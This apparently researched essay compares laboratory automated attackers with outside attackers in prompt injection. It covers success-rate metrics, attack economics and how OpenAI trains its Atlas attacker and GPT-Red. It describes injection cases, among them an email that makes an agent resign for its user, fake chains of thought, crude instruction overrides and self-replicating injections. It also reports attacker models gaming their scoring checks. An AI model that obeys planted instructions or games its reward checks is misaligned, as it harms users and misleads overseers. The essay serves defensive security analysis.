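# Automated Attackers in AI Laboratories and Real-World Adversaries: What Attacks Cost and Whether Defences Transfer

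## Attackers inside the laboratory and attackers outside it

In a prompt injection attack, someone writes text that makes a language model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on Atlas, the company's web browser, which has a built-in agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. An automated attacker placed an email in a test inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it came across the email, treated the instructions as authoritative and resigned on the user's behalf.

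An agent here is a model that takes actions with tools, such as browsing, sending email or running code. The attacker in the Atlas case was also a language model, which OpenAI had trained to search for injections so that the company could then train Atlas to resist them. It was a lab attacker, meaning an automated model that a developer runs with large computing resources and privileged access to the target. An outside attacker is anyone who attacks the deployed product without that access, such as a criminal, prankster, marketer or independent researcher. Practice against a lab attacker helps the public only to the extent that it also protects against outside attackers.

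### Why planted text can hijack a model

In direct injection, the person typing to the model tries to override instructions that the developer has set. Indirect injection is placed in material that the model reads while it works, such as a web page, an email or a file. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies an attack as direct if the model's main user mounts it and indirect if a third party does, in which case the user is often the victim. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form and showed that an attacker could reach other people's systems remotely by planting text where a model was likely to retrieve it.

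In a jailbreak, a related attack, a user tries to get content that the model should withhold, and the model can simply refuse. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, point out that an agent facing indirect injection can't simply refuse, because the user's request is legitimate and the planted instruction lies among data that the agent needs for the job. An agent that halts at every suspicious email resists the attack but doesn't finish the user's task.

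*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with a decades-old attack on databases in which text from a web form runs as a command. Programmers can stop the database attack with parameterised queries, which separate the command from the user's input so that the database never executes the input. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, because they receive everything as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text they process, and predict the next one. For example, a recruiter's system might ask a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve it. The model receives that line in the same sequence as the recruiter's request, and has no built-in mechanism for treating only the request as a command.

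Developers add their own marks by wrapping each stretch of text in a role label (user, tool output, the model's own reasoning), and they train models to give some roles more authority than others. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. An experiment in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) suggests why. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained simple classifiers to tell, from the internal activity of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which label a passage carried. They then applied the classifiers to a conversation in which all the text carried the user label. For passages in the style of a model's private reasoning, the classifiers gave an average probability of 85% to the reasoning label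 and 2% to the user label, so the model's internal activity reflected the style of those passages more than their actual label.

David C thinks developers may never fully fix this problem, because the remedies so far add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none built in. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) tried to build one in. Their design rotates the internal representation of every token that belongs to data, so that it differs from the same token in an instruction. Models with this design resisted injection better on benchmarks, even without dedicated safety training. The design reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, and developers of deployed products still rely heavily on teaching the model to behave as if the distinction were built in.

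### How developers test, train and keep score

Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes manual red teaming, where people write the attacks, from automated red teaming, where models or templates generate them. OpenAI uses both and also combines them, for instance by having people write a first batch of attacks and a model generate more from them.

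Adversarial training teaches a model to resist attacks by training it on them. In He and colleagues' procedure, the developer pairs a legitimate task, such as summarising an inbox, with a malicious one, such as forwarding a tax file. A red-teaming model then writes candidate injections. The developer stores each injection that works, along with both tasks, and trains the target model on these examples to ignore the planted instruction and still finish the legitimate task.

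Attacks also differ in whether they respond to the target. An attacker writes a static attack in advance and uses it unchanged, but revises an iterative attack after seeing what the target does. Security researchers often call iterative attacks "adaptive", a word that He and colleagues avoid using alone because machine-learning papers also apply it to attackers who merely know which defence is in place.

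A test result is hard to interpret without its threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker can see and change, and what its goals are. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the threat model for OpenAI's attacker of the same name. The attacker may alter a single tool response, such as one search result, or a small set of unprivileged files, but not the user's standing instructions to the agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original content of the place where it will insert the attack. It can query the target a limited number of times, and sometimes it then sees the target's whole run, often with the probabilities that the target assigned to each token. Its goals vary with the task and include extracting simulated private data and deleting a directory.

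The usual score is the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. A scenario is a fixed pairing of a legitimate task with a malicious goal. If an attacker makes 100 attempts in each of 10 scenarios and succeeds 10 times in all, the rate per attempt is 1%. The rate per scenario is 100% if there is one success in each scenario, but 10% if all ten are in the same scenario.

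Repetition alone pushes up the rate per scenario. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if each attempt has a 1% chance of success ($p$), 90 attempts have about a 60% chance of at least one success, although no single attempt has become more likely to work. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that anyone can therefore inflate this kind of success rate just by sampling more often.

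The formula is an idealisation, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, because iterative attackers learn between attempts and some scenarios are harder than others. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested five malicious tasks against an agent, and its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports an average success rate of 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attempt had the same independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed. The observed 80% suggests that some cases were much harder than average.

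Published figures do not always use the same measure, even within one document. *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the system, gives a rate per scenario when it compares GPT-Red with human testers and a rate per attempt when it tracks how successive models have held up. Both are legitimate. The rate per scenario is useful for assessing a determined attacker who needs to get in only once, while the rate per attempt is useful when someone sends the same message to thousands of inboxes and the number of victims matters.

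Measured success rates also depend on how success is defined. Nguyen and colleagues scored one family of jailbreaks at 96.0% when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and at 2.7% when a second model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. Injection tests can often use a clearer criterion, such as whether the agent sent a file.

### Five differences between the attackers

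Attackers inside the laboratory have far more computing power than those outside it. OpenAI trained GPT-Red on the scale of some of its largest post-training runs, post-training being the stage that turns a raw model into a usable product. Outside attackers may not need that much computing power. Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023 that prompt injection takes less skill and money than older attacks on machine-learning systems, and almost no knowledge of the model.

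Access to the target differs almost as much. The attacker behind the resignation email could try a draft in a simulator, read a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, then revise the draft and run it again before settling on a final one. OpenAI does not show those reasoning records to outsiders, and it counts them as an advantage, along with its "white-box" access to the model's internals and its knowledge of its own defences. An outside attacker usually has only black-box access, and someone who plants text on a web page may never learn what the agent did with it. Outsiders can narrow this gap by opening an account and rehearsing against their own copy of the agent, and He and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence and can query the agent repeatedly. Outsiders also attack the real product, with whatever files and connected apps its users have given it, while a laboratory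 works largely in simulation.

Attackers inside and outside the laboratory also differ in how many times they can try. A lab attacker can fail as often as its computing budget allows, and nobody bans it. Outsiders run risks when they fail. NIST lists query limits and bans among the available defences, and David C observes that someone honing an attack is likely to leave failed tool calls that an operator could detect. But there are many outsiders. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models, or roughly 600 attempts per person. An attack planted in a page is also repeated every time an agent reads the page. If 1% of attempts succeeded, a thousand readings would produce about ten hijackings.

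Outside attackers should be more varied than a lab attacker, because they are many separate people with their own ideas and motives, while a lab attacker is one model, or a line of related models, shaped by one system of rewards. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) draws on interviews with dozens of practitioners about how and why they attack language models. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reported in July 2026 that GPT-Red was weak at long exchanges and at hiding instructions in images, and that human testers kept catching things it missed. But OpenAI also saw its Atlas attacker use strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. Each side evidently uses some strategies that the other doesn't, and researchers have to measure how far they overlap.

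Motive may be the most important difference between attackers inside the laboratory and those outside it. Training rewards a lab attacker for any valid failure within the threat model, even one that would be useless to a thief. Outside attackers have particular aims, which NIST sorts into disrupting a service, corrupting its output, extracting private information and getting round restrictions on use. They may be motivated by profit, amusement or the hope of a publishable finding, and someone after profit will ignore a weakness that makes no money. CAISI's five malicious tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom, and a single average gives them equal weight.

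### The question

Suppose a developer trains a model on attacks found by a lab attacker until that attacker seldom succeeds. How much does this training lower the success rate of outside attackers, who have their own methods and goals, try as many times as their resources allow, and attack the product as people actually use it?

One view is that a defence that survives a stronger attacker will also survive a weaker one. The laboratory has more computing power and sees more of the target than an outsider does, so it should find whatever the outsider would find, and sooner. OpenAI makes a similar argument when it writes that privileged access raises the odds that its internal attacker "can outrun external adversaries". He et al. test the underlying assumption that a red-teaming model with a higher success rate uncovers more weaknesses, and that training on its discoveries therefore produces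 a more robust agent.

The opposing view is that training has fitted the defence to one attacker's methods. This argument depends on the distinction between an attack's wording and its strategy, the underlying way it misleads the model. For example, telling an agent that the user's task is already complete is one strategy, which can be phrased in thousands of ways. An automated attacker rewarded for success may keep reusing the few strategies that work, a problem known as mode collapse. It can then have a high success rate while exploring very little, and a model trained on its output may learn to spot only those few strategies. Wallace and colleagues accept that models quickly overfit to the attack patterns in small red-teaming datasets. They propose GPT-Red, which trains against a changing population of defenders, as a solution.

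Success rates rank attackers by overall strength, but a stronger attacker may miss weaknesses that a weaker one finds. Suppose a laboratory attacker finds 90 of a model's 100 weaknesses and an outsider knows only two. The outsider still gets in if either of those two is among the ten that the laboratory attacker missed.

Held-out tests, which use attacks, tasks or settings kept out of training, give the most direct evidence. The first view would gain support if people who took no part in the training, and who could revise their attacks and use strategies absent from the training data, failed about as often as the lab attacker does. It would also gain support if outsiders mostly rediscovered weaknesses that the laboratory already knew about. The second view would gain support if a model that almost never fell to the lab attacker fell readily to unfamiliar attacks that took little effort, or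 if a stronger lab attacker did not produce a stronger defence.

Evidence from inside the model could also help predict whether a defence will transfer to new attackers. Ye and colleagues distinguish between a model that identifies where text came from, and so ignores commands in a web page however they are phrased, and one that has memorised what common attacks look like. Only the first model's defence should still work when the attack changes.

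Some results would be weak evidence either way. A defence may stop static attacks that have circulated for years only because they were already in the training data. A low success rate after one attempt doesn't establish what the rate would be after a hundred, and an agent can score well by abandoning its tasks. A long period without known incidents may only mean that attackers have not yet found the product worth attacking.

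## What an attack costs and when it pays

An outside attacker who wants money will not exploit a weakness if doing so costs more than it brings in. A defence against such an attacker only has to make attacks unprofitable, even if some still succeed. Whether it does so depends on the attacker's costs, the success rate and the value of each success.

### Fixed costs, attempts and successes

A fixed cost is one that an attacker pays once, however many attacks follow, such as the price of a tool or the cost of training a red-teaming model. The cost per attempt is what each further try adds, such as the fee for one more query to the target. The cost per success is the whole bill divided by the number of attacks that reach their goal. If an attacker pays a fixed cost $F$ and then $c$ for each of $k$ attempts, and a share $p$ of the attempts succeed, the cost per success is

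$$\frac{F+kc}{kp}=\frac{F}{kp}+\frac{c}{p}.$$

The fixed part, $F/kp$, shrinks as the attacker makes more attempts, while $c/p$ stays the same. Halving the success rate doubles both.

*Agent Against Agent* (2026) reports that preparing PIMiner, an automated attacker, took about $115 worth of an expensive model, which a subscription covered, and about $20 in fees for the target models. After that, each new scenario required mainly queries to the target, with a limit of ten attack iterations. *AutoPI* (2026) compares PIMiner with another attacker, also called AutoPI. On two graphics processors (GPUs), PIMiner made about two attempts per minute and AutoPI made about 100. AutoPI's full run on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, took 51 GPU-hours, or about $100 at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour.

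These sums are tiny compared with the cost of training GPT-Red. *Agent Against Agent* notes that attackers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, often transfer poorly from one target model to another. Such an attacker may need retraining, at further cost, whenever the developer replaces the target model.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that the standard attack success rate counts an attack that works on the first query the same as one that uses up the whole budget. The paper proposes a metric that scores slower successes lower, but the difference is small. With the settings in its experiments, even the slowest success scores at least 0.8 out of 1. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) plots an attacker's chance of success against the computing power used. In its tests on models of different sizes, attacks on larger models took more computing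 power, but the models' resistance to jailbreaks didn't improve to the same degree. A defence can therefore increase the computing power an attack needs without making a patient attacker much less likely to succeed.

Defenders have fixed costs too, chiefly for finding attacks and training on them. They also pay for each message they filter and each action they ask a person to approve, and they lose the value of legitimate tasks that an overcautious agent abandons. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures part of the fixed cost in experiments on spam classifiers built from language models of several sizes. It counts all the computation a defender uses, including the search for attacks, until the attack success rate falls to 10% or less and stays there at the next check. Accuracy on ordinary messages must also stay within two points of its starting level.

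Larger models needed less compute, as a share of their original training compute, to reach that target. Training the classifiers against a weak attack that only adds random tokens took less compute, but no model of any size reached the target that way.

### The offence-defence balance

The idea of an offence-defence balance comes from the study of war. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, compare the cost of the forces that an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces that the defender has deployed. For a developer deciding whether to spend more on security, the useful version compares additional costs. If the defender spends an extra $\Delta D$, and the attacker must then spend an extra $\Delta A$ to get back to the old success rate, the balance is

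$$B=\frac{\Delta A}{\Delta D}.$$

A value above 1 favours defence at the margin, and a value below 1 favours offence.

The balance between offence and defence is separate from who has more money. If an attacker can cancel every $10 of extra defence with $1, the balance strongly favours offence, but a laboratory with a thousand times the attacker's budget can still outspend the attacker. The laboratory may prefer to spend that money on something else.

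Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured a version of this balance in computing power. They trained models to resist attacks that append a short string of tokens to a message. When the defender doubled the computing power used for this adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate without doubling its own. Attackers had the advantage at every model size studied, though it shrank as models grew. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more computing power than defending it. Most of the experiments used classifiers, so the result is only suggestive for agents that read email and use tools.

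Howe and colleagues compared percentages, but in money terms the balance depends heavily on whether an attacker can reuse a successful attack. Suppose a defender has spent $1 million on training and an attacker spends $10 on each target. If the defender doubles its spending, the attacker needs to spend only 41% more to keep up, or an extra $4.10 per target. If one attack works on every target, the attacker offsets the defender's extra $1 million with $4.10. If each of a million targets needs its own attack, the attacker must spend an extra $4.1 million, and the defender comes out ahead. Howe and colleagues' strongest attack is of the second kind, because they optimised it separately for each message.

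### Why most weaknesses go unused

Around 2011, about two billion people used the internet and most of them ignored most security advice, yet estimates put the share who had an account hijacked each year below 5%. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) tries to explain this gap. Two billion users can't each have a personal attacker, so most attackers target many people at once and pay for attacking all of them, including those on whom the attack fails. Security specialists often say that a system is only as strong as its weakest link, which is true in the different case where one determined attacker studies one victim.

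In Florêncio and Herley's model, an attacker who tries the same attack on $N$ users can expect to earn

$$U=(1-s)\sum_i p_iG_i-C(N).$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance that user $i$ falls for the attack, $G_i$ is what the attacker gains from that user, $C(N)$ is the cost of reaching everyone, and $s$ is the chance that a bank or other service stops the fraud afterwards. The attack is worth making only if $U$ is positive, and a few very easy victims aren't enough to make it positive.

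Their best-known example is a person who uses their dog's name as a banking password. Suppose 1% of people do this, 1% have a dog whose name a program can find online, and 1% have a bank username that a program can find. If these traits are unrelated, the attack opens one account in a million. A hundred attackers with the same idea would all open the same accounts and share the proceeds. If each account holds $100, each attacker can expect only a ten-thousandth of a cent per person attacked. The dog owners escape because too few people make the same mistake for the attack to be profitable.

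*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) divides attacks by how their costs grow with the number of victims. A scalable attack, such as spam, costs almost nothing more for each extra victim, while a targeted attack takes effort for each one. One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and brought in about $2,800, so if the sender broke even, each email cost less than a thousandth of a cent. For the same money, an attacker who spent an hour at the minimum wage on each victim would reach 386 people.

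Personalising an attack improves its success rate. Herley cites a phishing experiment in which generic emails fooled 16% of recipients and personalised ones fooled 72%. But a 4.5-fold improvement can't make up for reaching about 900,000 times fewer people. A targeted attacker therefore needs victims worth far more than average and a way to identify them. Herley notes that fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, so targeted attackers have reason to ignore almost everyone.

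Picking out good victims is difficult. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) considers an attacker who needs one success in every 20 attempts when only one person in 10,000 is worth attacking. The attacker must find a visible trait that is 500 times more common among worthwhile victims than among everyone else. Turning access into money is also difficult. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief with stolen passwords also needs "mules", people who receive the money and send it on by a route the bank can't reverse. Herley argues that the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does.

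How much of this protection carries over to AI agents depends on how alike the agents are. Florêncio and Herley conclude that everyone can be careless as long as people are careless in different ways. But the users of a popular agent all rely on the same model, so an injection that hijacks it for one user may hijack it for many. Users still differ in the files and accounts they connect and the tasks they set. So agents probably vary more in what an attacker can gain from them than in whether the attack works, which is weaker protection than Florêncio and Herley described.

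In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) challenge the idea that attackers must choose between reaching many people and giving each one close attention. They use much the same formula, in which an attack is worth the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing it. But they argue that language models change the inputs, because a model can do the reading and tailoring that used to take human labour.

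They tested this on a public archive of half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. A conventional scanning tool cost $1.50 to run and found about 300 passwords, and a little under 70% of its hits were correct. A language model found over 600, and more than 95% of its hits were correct. The cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100 to run, so the extra spending paid off if a password was worth more than about 40 cents. Without human help, a model also found material for blackmail, including an executive's affair with a colleague.

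Spread over 150 people, $60 to $100 is 40 to 67 cents each. That is far more than a spam email costs, but less than a tenth of the hourly wage in Herley's example. The result weakens Herley's argument that ordinary people are too poor to be worth individual attention. But a blackmailer would still have to obtain the emails, which the test started with, and collect the money. Carlini and colleagues concede that some of their attacks were still too expensive to run widely, but expect falling model prices to change that.

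Florêncio and Herley acknowledge that their model leaves out attackers who know the victim, want revenge or fame, or value one person's assets above the market price. It also leaves out the patient, well-funded groups known as advanced persistent threats.

### When an injection campaign pays

For an injection campaign, the condition for making a profit is

$$n\times p\times v>C,$$

where $n$ is the number of victims' agents that the attack reaches, $p$ is the success rate per agent reached, $v$ is what a success is worth to the attacker and $C$ is the total cost. According to Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, sellers on criminal forums advertise injection tools from about $150 a month. Every other number in the following example is invented.

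Suppose an attacker rents such a tool for a month and sends 100,000 emails, and 5% of them each reach a different agent that can act, for a total of 5,000 agents. If the subscription is the only cost, the attacker breaks even by making 3 cents per agent reached. At a success rate of 4%, the campaign hijacks 200 agents, and each must bring in 75 cents to cover the cost. If adversarial training cuts the success rate to 0.05%, the expected number of hijacked agents falls to 2.5, and each must bring in $60.

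| Emails sent | Success rate per agent reached | Expected successes | Value per success needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4% | 200 | $0.75 |
| 100,000 | 0.05% | 2.5 | $60 |
| 1,000,000 | 4% | 2,000 | $0.075 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 25 | $6 |

The training cuts the success rate by a factor of 80 and raises the break-even value by the same factor. An attacker who can send ten times as many emails for the same subscription lowers it again by a factor of ten. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, reporting on a talk by Herley, explains that once the infrastructure is in place, ten million phishing emails cost hardly more than five million. But larger mailings attract more notice, and the saving ends if an email provider blocks the sender.

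The example leaves out the cost of turning a hijacked agent into money. If that costs $20 per success, the break-even value is $20.75 at the higher success rate and $80 at the lower one, so the same training raises the break-even value less than fourfold. The attacker's total income still falls by a factor of 80. But when cashing out is the main expense, a few valuable victims can keep a campaign worthwhile even against a much better defence.

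What an attacker gains from a success can also differ greatly from the harm to the victim. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) examines AI agents that trade shares based on a news feed. Writing and posting a false item costs less than a cent, and one optimistic item made each agent place orders worth about $16,000, most of its $20,000 buying power. To profit, an attacker would have to trade ahead of those orders, which takes capital and a brokerage account. Even then, the paper estimates the gain at about $10 per agent. A thief might reasonably ignore this weakness, but someone who only wanted to cause disruption could do so very cheaply.

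Results from real campaigns also suggest caution about the success rate. Generic emails fooled 16% of people in the phishing experiment that Herley cites. By contrast, one spam campaign for pharmaceuticals made one sale per 12.5 million emails, and another that spread malicious software through fake greeting cards infected about four machines per million. The experiment and the campaigns measured different things, but the gap is so wide that anyone putting a laboratory success rate into the profit condition should first ask how many messages reach a working target.

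### Competition from ordinary fraud

Attackers will pass up a profitable attack if they can make more by doing something else. Florêncio and Herley list this among the reasons that workable attacks never appear. Researchers found a way to make European card terminals accept a stolen card without the right PIN. But the terminals also accepted American cards, which didn't need a PIN, so thieves had little reason to use the method.

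An attacker considering prompt injection could deceive people instead. Suppose the attacker in the example could use the same month and mailing list for ordinary phishing and clear $500. The injection campaign must then bring in $650 to match that. Each success must be worth $3.25 instead of 75 cents at a 4% success rate, and $260 instead of $60 at 0.05%. Proofpoint suspects that criminals have been slow to target AI systems because targeting people still works well.

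A defence can therefore look better than it is while easier victims are available. If people became harder to fool, or agents gained access to more money, the same success rate could make agents worth attacking, even if the model hadn't changed. The comparison also matters less when an attacker doesn't have to choose between people and agents. Adding an injection to an email that will be sent anyway costs very little, so even a low success rate may justify it.

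### Many attempts on one target

An attacker might also try thousands of times on one agent, instead of once on each of thousands as the mass mailer does. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$. At a success rate of 0.05% per attempt, the attacker has about a 39% chance of getting in within 1,000 attempts.

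The 39% holds only if each attempt is independent of the others. The same average could also arise if one agent in 2,000 always obeyed a particular injection and the others never did. Repeating that injection 1,000 times against a single agent would then leave the chance of success at 0.05%, the same as for one attempt. Two defences with the same measured attack success rate can therefore differ greatly in how well they withstand repeated attempts.

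Lohn (2026) observes in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* that today's mass attacks usually all fail or all succeed against a given target because they repeat one technique. Automated attackers that write a new injection each time do better, but their attempts still resemble one another. In the *AutoPI* comparison, PIMiner's success rate stopped rising after the 44th attempt.

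Earlier attempts can also make later ones more likely to succeed. Lohn considers a target with two layers of defence, each of which fails 2% of the time. An attacker who has to get past both in the same attempt needs 2,500 tries on average. If the attacker learns from each success and can get past a layer every time after beating it once, the average falls to about 98. An iterative attacker is closer to the second case.

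Detection works against persistent attackers because each failed attempt is another chance to catch them. In Lohn's calculation, 100,000 such learning attackers face 15 layers of defence, each of which takes about 20 attempts to break. If the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each attempt, the chance that anyone gets through is below 5%. Doubling the detection rate cuts that chance to about one in 100 million. Lohn assumes that the defender repairs every broken layer after catching someone, which is realistic when the repair means replacing a stolen password but harder when it means retraining a model.

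Even a little detection changes the earlier figure. If each failed attempt carries a 1% risk of a permanent ban, an attacker with a 0.05% success rate has less than a 5% chance of succeeding before being banned, no matter how many attempts the budget allows. This limit holds only if bans last, because an attacker who can open a new account for a few cents pays only slightly more per attempt.

### Is a filter that stops 99% of attacks worthless?

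The software developer Simon Willison responded to an account of Google DeepMind's automated red teaming in *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*. He argued that in security, a filter that catches 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless", because attackers look for the few that still work and need only one to get private data out. The economic reply is that such a filter makes each success a hundred times more expensive, so most attackers will give up or go elsewhere.

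Who is right depends partly on what the 99% measures. Suppose each injection fails on 99% of the agents it would otherwise have hijacked, and the attacker can't tell in advance which agents are still vulnerable. The mass mailer's success rate then falls from 4% to 0.04%, and the break-even value rises from 75 cents to $75. With the filter in place, the attack no longer pays for someone stealing things worth a few dollars each.

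Now suppose that 99% of injections fail on every agent and the remaining 1% work on nearly all of them. The attacker can test injections privately until one works, then send it to everybody. The filter raises the attacker's fixed cost by lengthening the search, but it doesn't protect victims once the search is over. At AutoPI's speed, 100 attempts take about a minute. Even if only one injection in 2,000 worked, finding it would take about 20 minutes if attempts were independent. Fees for querying the target would add to the cost, and the operator might notice the testing. Still, Willison's objection applies even to an attacker who makes very little from each victim.

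This attacker is limited by how long the winning injection keeps working. Herley points out that scalable attacks are very visible because they reach millions of people. Heavy use of the injection gives the developer examples to train on and a reason to act quickly. The attacker has to recover the cost of the search before the injection stops working, and then pay for another search.

Willison's argument is stronger when the attacker has a single valuable target. Suppose an attacker could gain $100,000 by exploiting a company's finance agent, and each independent attempt costs $1. If a filter stops 99% of attempts, a success costs $100 on average, and 100 attempts give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. A filter that stopped 99.99% would raise the average cost to $10,000, and the attack would still pay. The company would gain more by limiting the number of attempts, or by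 requiring a person to approve large payments so that a hijacked agent is worth less to the attacker.

The profit condition doesn't apply to attackers who aren't after profit. A stalker who wants one person's messages won't move on to an easier victim, and an intelligence service may spend more than any criminal could recover. The filter stops these attackers only if it uses up their money or patience, or gets them caught, before an attempt succeeds.

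## How a laboratory trains an automated attacker

By late 2024, automated attackers could write far more attacks than people could. But OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reports that these attackers tended either to reuse known strategies or to produce new ones that didn't work. To get more varied attacks, OpenAI had one language model brainstorm examples of illicit advice and trained another to trick ChatGPT into giving that advice. OpenAI rewarded the attacking model for succeeding and gave it a further reward for differing from past attempts.

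An attacker that targets a chatbot can tell from a single reply whether it has obtained illicit advice. An agent may take dozens of steps before it sends the wrong email or transfers money, so an attacker that targets agents has to learn from successes that come late and, at first, rarely.

### The Atlas attacker

In December 2025, OpenAI described its automated attacker for the Atlas browser agent. According to OpenAI, most earlier automated red teaming had found simple failures, such as getting a model to output a particular string or make one unintended tool call. The Atlas attacker could steer an agent through a harmful task lasting tens or hundreds of steps.

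OpenAI trained its automated attacker by reinforcement learning, partly because that method works even when the reward arrives only at the end of a long task. It also trained some of its most capable models directly as attackers, so general improvements in its models should produce better attackers.

The records from its simulated trials gave the attacker much more information than the mere fact that an attack had failed. For example, if the agent read the injection but dismissed it as irrelevant to the user's request, the record would show that the agent had noticed the text and why it had ignored it.

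When the attacker found a new class of injection, OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against it, prioritising attacks that still worked, and released that version to all Atlas users. OpenAI also used records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions it gives the model. It says it can put techniques seen in real attacks through the same process, which would add some of the variety of outside attackers to the training data. But its account does not give the attacks' success rate before or after the update, so readers cannot tell how much the agent improved.

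### Training attacker and defenders together

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, learns by self-play, in which models improve by competing against each other. It trains alongside a group of defenders, the models that it tries to hijack. Wallace and colleagues outline a round of training for indirect injection that runs roughly as follows:

1. The training system picks a task, such as researching a question on the web, and a defender to carry it out.
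2. It picks a place where an outsider could have planted text, usually the output of a tool, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to post a secret key to a website.
3. GPT-Red drafts attacks, tries them on the defender and submits one.
4. Automated checks reject the attack if it breaks the rules of the scenario.
5. The defender comes across the attack partway through its task and continues from there.
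6. The training system rewards each side according to the result and updates both models.

GPT-Red receives a reward when a valid attack achieves the goal. The defender receives one only if it both resists the attack and finishes the user's task, so it gains nothing by stopping work whenever something looks odd. In direct injection, a program can often check whether the defender broke an instruction, for example by revealing a PIN, and one side's gain is then usually the other's loss. For jailbreaks, the training system scores how close the defender's answer came to the most harmful answer possible. GPT-Red is rewarded for raising that score and the defender for lowering it.

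An attacker rewarded only for success could learn to cheat, for instance by editing parts of the scenario that no outsider could reach. Programs and language models therefore check each submission, and an invalid attack receives no reward. The checks may require the text to match the format of the tool's normal output or stay within a length limit. If GPT-Red replaces an image, the new one must keep the facts that the defender needs for the original task. In jailbreak training, the checks also reject requests that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for a translation.

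Wallace and colleagues consider these checks highly effective, but they base this on their own inspection and give no error rate. Some of their attackers found loopholes in the scoring. In one direct-injection scenario, the defender had instructions never to output symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked it to reply in Chinese, and the scoring program counted the characters as a violation. They describe such tricks as common. A model that learns to resist them may score better in training without becoming any safer for its users.

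### Many defenders in place of one

In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. Wallace and colleagues got more variety by using many defenders, especially defenders robust to different types of attack. No single trick worked on all of them, so the attacker had to look for each model's particular weakness.

They checked this by training an early attacker against nine fixed defenders, then testing whether attacks that had beaten one defender also beat the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, which suggests the attacker had tailored them. This is only indirect evidence of variety, because an attacker could tailor its wording to nine models while using a few underlying strategies. For the finished GPT-Red, the claim of strong diversity is based on the researchers' reading of its attacks.

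Training the defenders at the same time also helped. When only the attacker learned, it became good at beating the model it practised on, but it did worse against others and was more likely to suffer mode collapse. In self-play, where both sides learned, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy and dipped when the defender learned to resist. The attacker used crude commands to ignore earlier instructions early in training and fake chains of thought later. A fake chain of thought is planted text that imitates the target's private reasoning so that the target mistakes it for its own. Later versions of the attacker did better against almost every version of the defender, old or new, so they had apparently kept their earlier skills.

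The final training run started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and used GPT-5.5 and earlier models as defenders. OpenAI built most of the scenarios by converting ordinary training tasks, including web research, email, calendars, coding and using a computer through screenshots. It let the attacker edit one piece of each scenario. GPT-Red therefore practised on much the same work that OpenAI trains its products to do.

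The training run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of post-training for recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest safety training run ever documented. They focused less on images, long exchanges and jailbreaks, which they plan to cover more fully.

Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that GPT-Red found injections that make an agent copy the attack into its own outgoing emails or files. OpenAI's examples showed single agents copying the text, not the attack spreading from agent to agent, and the company saw no effect outside simulation. OpenAI then made self-replication an explicit goal in GPT-Red's training so that future models can learn to resist it.

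### What the attacker can see and change

GPT-Red writes its drafts as files and has a tool that runs the defender on them. The tool can return the defender's run, its token probabilities, and feedback from judge models that assess the attempt. The probabilities can show whether a failed attempt came close to succeeding. GPT-Red can also write code that tests many variations at once, and in one example it used a systematic search to find a secret PIN.

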